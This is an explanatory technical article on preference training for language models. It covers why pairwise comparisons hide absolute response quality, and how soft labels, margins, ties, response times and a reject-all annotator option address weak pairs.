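# Learning from preferences when every sampled response is poor

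## What a choice between two responses does and does not say

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between its responses. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and training on many thousands of these picks makes the model more likely to write the kind of response people choose. The method grew out of research on simulated robots and video games and later became a standard stage in building chat assistants, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its weakness is that it relies on relative judgments. An annotator can pick the better of two bad responses, and that pick is recorded in the same way as a pick between two excellent ones.

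*Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding et al., 2024) includes a routing puzzle in which lines of given lengths join six numbered points, and the task is to find the shortest route from point 0 to point 4. The right answer is 0→3→4, with length 4. Two model answers are both wrong: 0→2→3→4, with length 6, and 0→3→2→4, with length 5. An annotator who has to choose between them should take the second, because it is one unit too long instead of two.

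### From a choice to a score

The annotator's choice becomes a *preference pair*, which consists of the prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In our example, $y_w$ is the route of length 5 and $y_l$ is the route of length 6. The pair does not include the correct length, 4. A pair like this, in which both responses are poor, is a *weak pair*. Some annotators rate the responses on a finer scale, such as five points from "A much better" to "B much better". But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, almost everyone reduces those ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

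The classical procedure then trains a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Nobody supplies the numbers. Training has to infer them from the choices, and for that it needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

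The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

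Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair it minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.693 when the two scores are equal, 0.313 when the chosen response leads by one point, and 0.049 when it leads by three. In the routing puzzle, training pushes the score of the length-5 route above that of the length-6 route, with less force as the lead grows.

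### The constant that cancels

Now add some number $c(x)$ to every score for a given prompt. It can be any number, and a different one for each prompt, as long as all responses to the same prompt get the same addition. Write the new scores as $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = \big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so it stays the same for the pair. It also stays the same for the whole dataset, since every pair compares two responses to the same prompt.

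Suppose a reward model gives the responses to one prompt scores of 2 and 1, and the responses to another prompt scores of −1 and −2. In both cases the difference is 1, so the Bradley–Terry probability is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$ and the loss is 0.313. Adding 3 to both scores in the second pair turns them into the scores of the first without changing the loss. The comparisons therefore give no grounds for concluding that the responses in the first pair are good and those in the second are bad, though that may be true. The routing puzzle's two wrong answers could be scored (2, 1) or (−1, −2) with the same loss.

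Choices between responses to the same prompt do not determine the rewards' absolute level, because adding a constant to all of that prompt's rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call this a well-known under-specification. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero because the data could not fix their position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute utility. Comparing responses to different prompts would help somewhat, because the two prompts' constants would no longer cancel. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. Even with comparisons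 across prompts, one constant shared by all prompts would remain undetermined, and so would the reward at which a response becomes good enough.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant lead to the same best policy (the *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses). The missing constant therefore wouldn't matter if the reward of every possible response were known, because the policy should move toward the better ones wherever zero lies. But real training uses only a handful of samples. When all of them are bad, knowing the constant would help a great deal, because it would show that the good responses must be somewhere else.

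### The same gap in DPO

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to skip the separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF: earn a high reward without drifting far from the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best policy for that goal has a known form, in which the reference model's probability for each response grows or shrinks exponentially with the reward:

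$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can afford to compute it. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone. It is one of the constants that cancel, and so the property that hides the quality of a weak pair is also what makes DPO possible. The remaining term is the *implicit reward*, the scaled log-ratio of policy to reference model. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

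$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward.

Unlike a reward model's score, the implicit reward has a meaningful zero. A response has zero reward when the policy is exactly as likely to produce it as the reference model was, so zero indicates no change in probability and doesn't measure quality. With $\beta = 1$, the earlier implicit rewards of (2, 1) and (−1, −2) both give a DPO loss of 0.313, but they describe different changes. With (2, 1), the chosen response has become about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one 2.7 times as likely. With (−1, −2), they have fallen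 to 0.37 and 0.14 times their old probability, and the freed probability has gone to responses that the annotator never saw. If both responses are wrong routes, the second outcome is clearly better, provided the freed probability goes to sensible responses.

### Order, gap and level

A training signal about two responses can carry three kinds of information. The *order* is which response is better. The *gap* is how much better it is. The *level* is how good the two are in themselves, including whether either reaches the *acceptability threshold*, the quality a response needs before a person counts it as good enough. Routes of length 5 and 6 have the same order and gap as routes of length 4 and 5. If the right answer is the route of length 4, only the level shows that the second pair contains it and the first pair does not.

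A single choice shows which response the annotator preferred, but not by how much. Repeated choices give some information about the gap. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry model puts it about one point ahead. In practice, as Sun and colleagues note, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to estimate gaps from similar pairs elsewhere in the data. Even then, a Bradley–Terry gap measures how reliably people agree on which response is better. When the task is to find the shorter route, it is easy to see that a route of length 5 beats one of length 6. If 99 in 100 people choose it, the model puts the two routes 4.6 points apart, although their lengths differ by only one unit.

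Adding annotators to compare two responses doesn't show how good either response is in absolute terms. A "tie" button doesn't help either, because annotators would mark two equally hopeless answers the same way as two equally good ones. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down does provide this information, because the annotator judges one response by itself.

Trained reward models can learn more about level than the algebra suggests. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled responses to many prompts, kept the 30 percent that a reward model scored highest, and checked how helpful human raters had found them. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change any within-prompt ranking, but it removes most of the scores' information about level. The rated helpfulness of the kept responses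 fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The two largest drops came from models trained purely on pairwise preferences. So those two models had learned something useful about level without any training signal for it, presumably because one network scores every prompt and bad answers to different prompts share some features.

This is a lucky by-product, and it can be improved on. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models on ratings, with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At the larger of two sizes, the version without the term did slightly better on the usual measure of a reward model, how often it orders pairs of responses to the same prompt correctly (76.1 percent against 75.3). But human raters had scored the set of responses it selected 0.118 points lower than the set selected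 by the version with the term.

### Why annotators compare anyway

Comparisons lose the information about level that ratings carry, but researchers collect them mostly because people are better at comparing than at scoring. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this on seven crowdsourcing tasks with 100 people each, randomly assigning each person to score items or compare them. After the researchers converted the scores into orderings, comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. The difference in error rates varied a lot. When people judged distances between cities, the error rate was 17 percent for comparing and 46 percent for scoring, while for advertising taglines it was 29 percent for comparing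 and 31 percent for scoring.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings by comparison and by rating. Agreement among the experts, on a measure where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This gap is probably due largely to people using a numerical scale differently. But the comparisons alone gave a ranking in arbitrary units, and Zhao and colleagues needed the ratings on which experts agreed to place it on a scale from 1 to 5. AI judges also have trouble with numerical scales. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two models judged descriptions of a simulated moon landing. The stronger model ranked them more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it bunched its scores near the extremes.

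Comparisons don't always save time. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports no significant time saving on a simple captioning task, though its eight participants found comparisons more natural. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists reduced bias and inconsistency among the benefits of comparisons, but warns that each label carries so little information that reward models are prone to crediting the wrong features.

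### Learning from two wrong answers

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternatives shown without being correct in any absolute sense, and that models can learn from well-labeled data even when every answer is wrong. Yao and colleagues tested this by discarding all correct answers, using GPT-4o or a measure of distance from the truth to decide which wrong answer was less wrong, and training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the resulting pairs with DPO. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points over four tasks. On shortest-route puzzles, it rose from 14.2 percent to as much as 30.3 percent. Pairs with a correct chosen answer did better overall, with an average gain of up to 13.4 points on three of the tasks, so wrong-only data seems useful mainly when correct answers aren't available.

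A preference pair teaches the model which direction to change in, even when both responses are poor. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) shows this with a toy goal, writing more bold section headings. The model initially wrote 5.9 headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. Both responses in each pair had fewer headings than the model already wrote, but the preference for more was enough to raise the count, and nothing in the pairs set a limit.

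There are two risks when every sampled response is poor. The first is reinforcing the least bad response. A reward model trained only on wrong routes will rank the length-5 route highest. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the top-scored one, will then serve that route to users, and DPO may make it more likely at the expense of the correct route, which was never sampled. The second risk is learning nothing from prompts the model cannot yet answer. This happens when a developer discards the pair to avoid the first risk. It also happens in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each sample against its group's average, because there is no signal when all the samples fail equally.

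## Rankings that record how confident the annotator was

An annotator who has to choose between two poor responses may well hesitate. If so, recording that hesitation would give developers an easy way to catch such pairs, because unsure choices could count for less in training. Annotators can express their confidence on a graded scale or by declaring a tie, and developers can estimate it from how many people agreed or how long a choice took. All of these help developers judge how much better one response is than the other, which a choice alone mostly doesn't show, but they help much less in judging whether either response is any good.

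Graded scales are the most direct way to record an annotator's confidence. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, annotators chose a response and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 to +3 with no zero. The sign gives the winner, and 1, 2 and 3 stand for slightly better, better and much better. Annotators could also mark that neither response was valid.

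The same grade can mean different things to different annotators. In HelpSteer3, the overall scores from one vendor's annotators peaked near −2 and +2, while those from a second vendor, which handled the multilingual prompts, peaked near 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who wants to use the grades still has to convert them from words into numbers.

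### Soft labels

The Bradley–Terry loss treats every recorded choice as certain. A *soft label* replaces the certain choice with a probability $p$ that the first response is better. Writing $\Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ for the score gap, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $p = 1$ the second term vanishes and the ordinary loss is left. The slope of the soft loss is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the label:

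$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With a label of 0.55, the loss is lowest when the score gap $\Delta$ is $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20$. With a label of 0.75, it is lowest at 1.10. With a label of 1, every increase in $\Delta$ lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until it ends or other pairs counteract it. A dataset that contains only "chosen" and "rejected" gives the preferred response a label of 1 even when the annotator was only 55 percent sure.

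The same formula works in DPO, with $\Delta$ as the difference between the two implicit rewards. A soft label that accurately records an annotator's near-indifference can still change the policy a lot, depending on $\beta$. For example, a label of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of only 0.20. At the common setting $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for that label multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 7.4, compared with the reference model.

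One way to get $p$ is to convert the grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75 percent of people would prefer the response, which gives a number that can be used directly in the loss. Their method assumes that the mean label equals the true share of people who prefer the response. Another way is to ask annotators for a probability. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026), researchers state a confidence $c$ in their choice, so $p = c$ if they chose the first item and $p = 1-c$ if they chose the second. The paper uses these probabilities only to weight its evaluation, and trains on the choices alone.

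The third option is to ask several people and use the share who prefer the first response. This needs many more people than most projects hire. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a share between 0.3 and 0.7 to within 10 percentage points takes 28 to 97 annotations per pair, depending on the share and the confidence required. Telling 0.55 from 0.50 is much harder. It takes about 1,000 judgments to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the rule of thumb Lee (2026) gives for comparing two models in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*. HelpSteer3 had three to five annotators per pair. With three, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a small panel can't measure a soft label of 0.55, which is more useful for understanding the loss.

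### Margins and weights

Meta used the grades differently. It kept the label at 1 and required a larger score gap when the preference was stronger:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The *margin* $m$ is large for "significantly better" and small for the weaker grades. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, so the margin is 3. At a score gap of 3, the ordinary loss is down to 0.049 but the margin loss is still 0.693, so the model keeps learning from the pair.

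A margin strengthens the push from confident choices but does nothing to restrain unsure ones. With a margin of zero, a "negligibly better" pair is still an ordinary win, and its best gap is still infinite. The simplest way to restrain it is to multiply the loss by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}} = -w\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) weights each pair by the confidence of a small model that stands in for the annotator. The weight is near 0 when the small model gives the two responses similar scores and near 1 when the scores are far apart. If the annotator states a probability $p$ that one response is better, a natural choice of weight is $w = 2|p - 0.5|$, which *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* uses in its evaluation. This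 weight is 0 when $p = 0.5$, 0.10 when $p = 0.55$, and 1 when the annotator is certain.

At a score gap of zero, this weight and the soft label have exactly the same effect, but their effects diverge as the gap grows. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upward, measured as the negative of the loss's slope. A negative number means the loss pushes the gap back down.

| How the pair enters the loss | Gap 0 | Gap 0.2 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 |
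|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain win | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| Win with margin 1 | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.500 | 0.119 |
| Win with weight 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.005 |
| Soft label 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.000 | −0.181 | −0.403 |

The weighted loss keeps increasing the reward margin between the two responses, though slowly, while the soft-label loss increases it only up to 0.20 and reduces any larger margin. The soft label seems better for a pair that people split 55 to 45. A weight is safer when the confidence number is only a rough guide, because a wrong soft label changes the training target, while a wrong weight changes how fast the model learns.

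The gains from margins have been modest. *Llama 2* reports better accuracy for its helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), adding a margin to all the data helped, but on strong preferences a margin alone did little and worked better with soft labels. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale. Liu and colleagues note that Meta still collected four grades but treated the top two as equal and discarded the rest. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using preference strength has not become standard practice.

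Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, put strength-based margins into DPO and had a reward model compare the results with plain DPO on 800 prompts. The version with margins won 50.6 percent of the comparisons with a 1-billion-parameter model, which is no better than chance, and 54.8 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. Larger gains came when they also corrected for response length and divided by a learned number $q(x)$ for each prompt:

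$$\frac{\Delta - \tau\, m(k)}{q(x)}$$

Here $k$ is the stated strength, $m(k)$ is the margin assigned to it, and $\tau$ is a constant that scales all margins. A large $q(x)$ makes the loss less sensitive for prompts where the margins and the learned gaps tend to disagree. With both changes, the win rates rose to 61.5 and 65.3 percent. Without the learned $q(x)$, the larger model won 56.6 percent, so much of the gain came from treating some prompts as noisier than others. Khorasani and colleagues warn that a large $q(x)$ may reflect uncertain annotators, a hard task, an unclear request or errors in the models used to fit it, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model has failed on the prompt.

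Some methods try to work without strength labels. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) let the sensitivity $\beta$ vary from pair to pair and learn its distribution from ordinary choices. They report a gain of 11.2 points for one model. But when Khorasani and colleagues ran a version of it on HelpSteer3 without extensive retuning, it did not beat DPO, winning 49.4 and 48.1 percent of comparisons.

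### Ties

A tie button lets annotators decline to pick a winner. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for this answer, and in 1967 Rao and Kupper extended it by adding a threshold $\alpha$ for the smallest difference a judge can notice. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, the probabilities are

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\Delta - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(\Delta - \alpha)\,\sigma(-\Delta - \alpha)$$

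Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set $\nu = 3$, so that equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. When the responses' scores differ by 1, the better response wins 48 percent of the time, ties 42 percent and loses 11 percent. The loss for a recorded tie is $-\log P(\text{tie})$, which is lowest when the scores are equal, so training on ties pulls the two scores together.

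Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarization. For translation, a model generated 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO made the results worse almost everywhere, as one would expect, because plain DPO treats those tiny differences as real wins. The tie-aware versions of DPO could use the same pairs without that harm. Adding ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model.

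A soft label of 0.5 has a similar effect without the extra parameter, which is why Liu and colleagues prefer it. They note that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people tie, and that a five-grade scale would need more thresholds. With the number of training pairs fixed at 32,768, they found that making a quarter of them ties raised accuracy on familiar data from 92.2 to 93.4 percent for a Llama model and from 93.6 to 94.7 percent for a Gemma model. The effect of ties was uneven on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models. When all the pairs were ties, accuracy fell to chance or below, because a reward model can fit every tie by giving all responses the same score.

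Modeling ties doesn't help flag weak pairs, because the tie probability also depends only on $\Delta$. In the translation experiment, a tied pair could have been the two best of the 32 versions or the two worst, and the loss would have treated both cases the same.

### Response time

Annotators tend to decide faster when one response is clearly better, and an annotation website can log the time without extra effort. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model from psychology, to turn these times into reward gaps. In this model, the annotator's evidence starts at zero and drifts toward one response at a speed equal to the reward gap, with random noise. The annotator chooses when the evidence reaches $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$.

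The jitter averages out to zero, so the average end point equals the drift speed multiplied by the average time. Rearranged, this gives

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average end point}}{\text{average response time}}$$

The chance of ending at $+\tfrac12$ is $\sigma(\Delta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Response time adds information when the gap $\Delta$ is so large that people almost always choose the better response. They do so 99.3 percent of the time with a gap of 5 and 99.995 percent with a gap of 10, and it would take hundreds of choices to tell those two cases apart. But the average response time halves, from 0.099 to 0.050 in the model's units. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses response times in reward learning, with a loss designed so that small errors in the estimated times don't bias the learned rewards.

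Real response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how long the responses are. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore use only the order of the times, and compare times only within a group such as one annotator's choices. Suppose an annotator made two choices, the first faster than the second, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses. Training maximizes

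$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The first factor favors a larger gap for the faster choice. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which keeps both gaps positive. With one choice in the group, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability. Any measure of preference strength can replace speed, including stated grades or the number of annotators who agreed.

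Kaufmann and colleagues compared different measures of confidence on the same dataset, MultiPref, in which four of 227 crowdworkers judged each pair. They trained every version 30 times with different splits of the data. Ranking pairs by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry baseline, and matched the baseline with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking by stated strength ("slight" or "clear") raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time did poorly, probably because the time crowdworkers spent on required ratings and written reasons obscured the time they spent choosing. In simulations with cleaner times, ranking by response time needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match the baseline.

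### How much strength labels tell

Annotators' grades do carry information, despite the weak result for stated strength. Meta checked how often its reward models picked the same response as the annotator on held-out pairs. The helpfulness model did so for 80.7 percent of pairs marked "significantly better", 67.5 percent marked "better", 60.9 percent marked "slightly better" and 54.7 percent marked "negligibly better/unsure". The safety model's agreement on safety pairs fell from 94.3 percent at the highest grade to 55.3 percent at the lowest. So choices with the lowest grade are close to coin flips, and it is reasonable to give them less influence.

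Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured preference strength by the gap between a reward model's scores. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half, compared with fewer than 40 percent among the fifth with the smallest. They conclude that developers should filter out the small-gap pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues found that some ties help. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the pairs Lin and colleagues filtered were labeled with a definite winner, while Liu and colleagues' ties were labeled 0.5.

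The clearest evidence for finer labels comes from a simulation. Liu and colleagues treated a strong reward model's scores as the truth and converted them into labels with two, three or five levels. They then trained small reward models on each set, with five runs per setting. The Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench was 76.7 percent with two levels, 80.2 with three, 81.0 with five, and 81.9 with the exact probabilities as labels. The Gemma model gained about as much from moving from two levels to three, but nothing more from five. On familiar data, the differences were about half a point at most. The simulated annotators were designed to be right on average, and real ones are not, so these results are best read as an estimate of what good strength labels could achieve.

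Khorasani and colleagues checked real labels in HelpSteer3. They hid one annotator's vote, kept only cases where all the others agreed on the winner, and checked whether the hidden vote picked the same winner. Across 7,165 hidden votes, it did so 96.35 percent of the time when the others' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5, and 100 percent of the time when it was higher. The difference of 3.65 points has a 95 percent interval of 2.98 to 4.32. In a larger sample of 57,566 votes, the difference was 4.2 points.

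The way Wang and colleagues cleaned the dataset guarantees most of this result. For each pair, they kept only the three labels closest to one another, and they dropped the pair if those three still spread over more than 2 points. A dissenting −1 can remain alongside two labels of +1, but not alongside +1 and +2, because the spread would be 3. After this cleaning, no annotator can disagree with two colleagues whose average strength is above 1, so the 100 percent agreement would appear even if the grades were uninformative. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the grades are informative. Meta's accuracy figures and the gain from annotator agreement in MultiPref are better evidence.

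### Whether low confidence marks a poor pair

So confidence carries information about the gap between two responses, but it can help detect weak pairs only if people are less sure when both responses are poor. Annotators may also be unsure because both responses are excellent, because the choice is a matter of taste, as with two poems in different styles, or because they can't tell which is better, as is common with long proofs or unfamiliar code. A label of 0.55 also doesn't distinguish one person who is 55 percent sure from 100 people who are all certain but split 55 to 45.

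Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, suggest that draws are more common when both answers are good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate the queries from 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity on scales from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries as on other queries, and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, probably because almost any model can answer a very easy question and both models give the same reply when there is one right answer. Draws were not significantly more common on the hardest queries, where one would expect both models to fail most often.

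This is limited evidence against reading a draw as a sign of failure. An AI model guessed the difficulty, and nobody checked whether the answers were right. Tang and colleagues also put all draws in one class, so a vote that both answers were bad counts the same as a vote that both were good. They found that the difference between two models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw, whereas Lee reports that ties concentrate among models with nearly even win rates. So it's also unsettled how well a draw indicates a small gap between the models.

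Psychology offers some support for the original idea. *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making* summarizes experiments in which people rated options and then chose between them. They were faster and more confident when the options differed more in value, but also when the options' combined value was higher. Two poor options should therefore produce slower and less confident choices than two good ones with the same difference in value, so confidence can contain a little information about how good the options are overall. But a developer who sees a slow, unsure choice can't tell whether the options were poor or merely close. Lee and Pezzulo (2026) note in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* that uncertainty about what each option is worth also slows people down and makes their choices less predictable.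 And even among equally difficult choices, people make the confident ones faster, according to *Evidence or Confidence*.

Response speed also depends on the task. In *Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice*, people either chose one item from a set or judged how much they liked the set as a whole. When choosing, their speed depended mostly on how much better the chosen item was than the rest. When judging the set, they were fastest for the best and worst sets and slowest for those in between. A judgment of the whole set therefore indicates how good the set is, but the speed of that judgment doesn't distinguish excellent sets from terrible ones.

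Annotators can also be confident when both responses are bad. In the routing puzzle, nearly everyone would prefer the route of length 5 to the route of length 6, though both are wrong. This pair would get a soft label close to 1, the largest margin and full weight, and the annotator would probably decide quickly. If the developer gives low-confidence pairs less influence, this pair gains influence relative to the rest of the dataset, and training favors the wrong route of length 5 more strongly. A pair of excellent essays that people split over 55 to 45 would have almost no effect on training.

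Confidence weighting corrects the size of the update, so that a preference close to a coin flip doesn't change the policy as much as a unanimous one. This protects the policy from noise in good and bad pairs alike. It can't add information about how good the responses are in absolute terms, because all the losses above still depend only on the difference between the two scores. Meta collected such information for its safety data separately, by having annotators record whether the responses were safe alongside the preference and its grade. In 47 percent of the pairs both were safe, in 18 percent only the preferred one was, and in 35 percent both were unsafe.

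## Letting annotators reject every response

The simplest way to find out whether both responses are bad is to give annotators an option to say so. NVIDIA did this when it collected preferences for its open HelpSteer datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe seven options: three grades of preference in each direction, and "Neither response is valid". They left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

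The guidelines tell annotators to reject both responses if neither follows the instructions or gives a correct answer, and only for "egregious issues". If both responses follow the prompt without a critical error, the annotator has to pick one, even if both are mediocre. One example in the guidelines is the question "What time is it in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco?" One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm. The right answer is 5 am the next day, or 4 am during daylight saving time, so the annotator should reject both. Without that option, an annotator could still have ranked 10 pm higher because it is closer to the right answer. Annotators would presumably also reject two wrong routes in the routing puzzle, although some people may not consider a route that is one unit too long egregious.

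For the later HelpSteer3 dataset, Wang and colleagues added a numerical condition. Annotators rated each response's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5 and could reject both responses only if both scored 2 or lower.

Annotators seem to have rarely rejected both responses in HelpSteer2-Preference, though there is no exact figure. Each pair went to three to five annotators, and fewer than 10 percent of pairs had fewer than three useful labels after setting aside rejections and skipped tasks. Wang and colleagues excluded the rejections before training. In HelpSteer3, a single rejection removed the whole pair. If each of three annotators has an independent 20 percent chance of rejecting a pair, this rule removes it 49 percent of the time. The rule makes sense for a dataset meant to teach which response is better, but it discards the pairs that show where models fail.

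### A choice with a third option

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, keep the rejections and train on them. They borrow a model from economics in which a shopper comparing products can also leave without buying anything, which economists call the *outside option*. The equivalent here is the *reject-all option*, written $y_0$, which an annotator can choose instead of any of the responses $y_1, \dots, y_J$.

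The model gives each response a value $\tilde r(x,y_j)$ and gives the reject-all option a value $C(x)$, which is the acceptability threshold for that prompt. It then adds random noise to each value, drawn independently from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and assumes that the annotator takes the option with the highest total. This leads to

$$P(y_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{\tilde r(x,y_i)}}{e^{C(x)} + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{\tilde r(x,y_j)}}$$

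Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{C(x)}$, and writing $r(x,y) = \tilde r(x,y) - C(x)$ for the distance above the threshold, gives

$$P(y_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{r(x,y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator is $e^0$, because the reject-all option now has a score of zero. In the first section, the scores (2, 1) and (−1, −2) fitted the same comparisons equally well. With a third option, they lead to very different predictions:

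| Scores | Picks the first | Picks the second | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| (−1, −2) | 24% | 9% | 67% |

Among annotators who pick a response, 73 percent pick the first in either case, just as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. So the new option doesn't change what the scores mean for ranking. But adding 3 to both scores now lowers the rejection rate from 67 percent to 9 percent, so the constant no longer cancels. Dividing the two probabilities above and taking the logarithm gives each score directly:

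$$r(x,y_i) = \log \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(\text{reject all} \mid x)}$$

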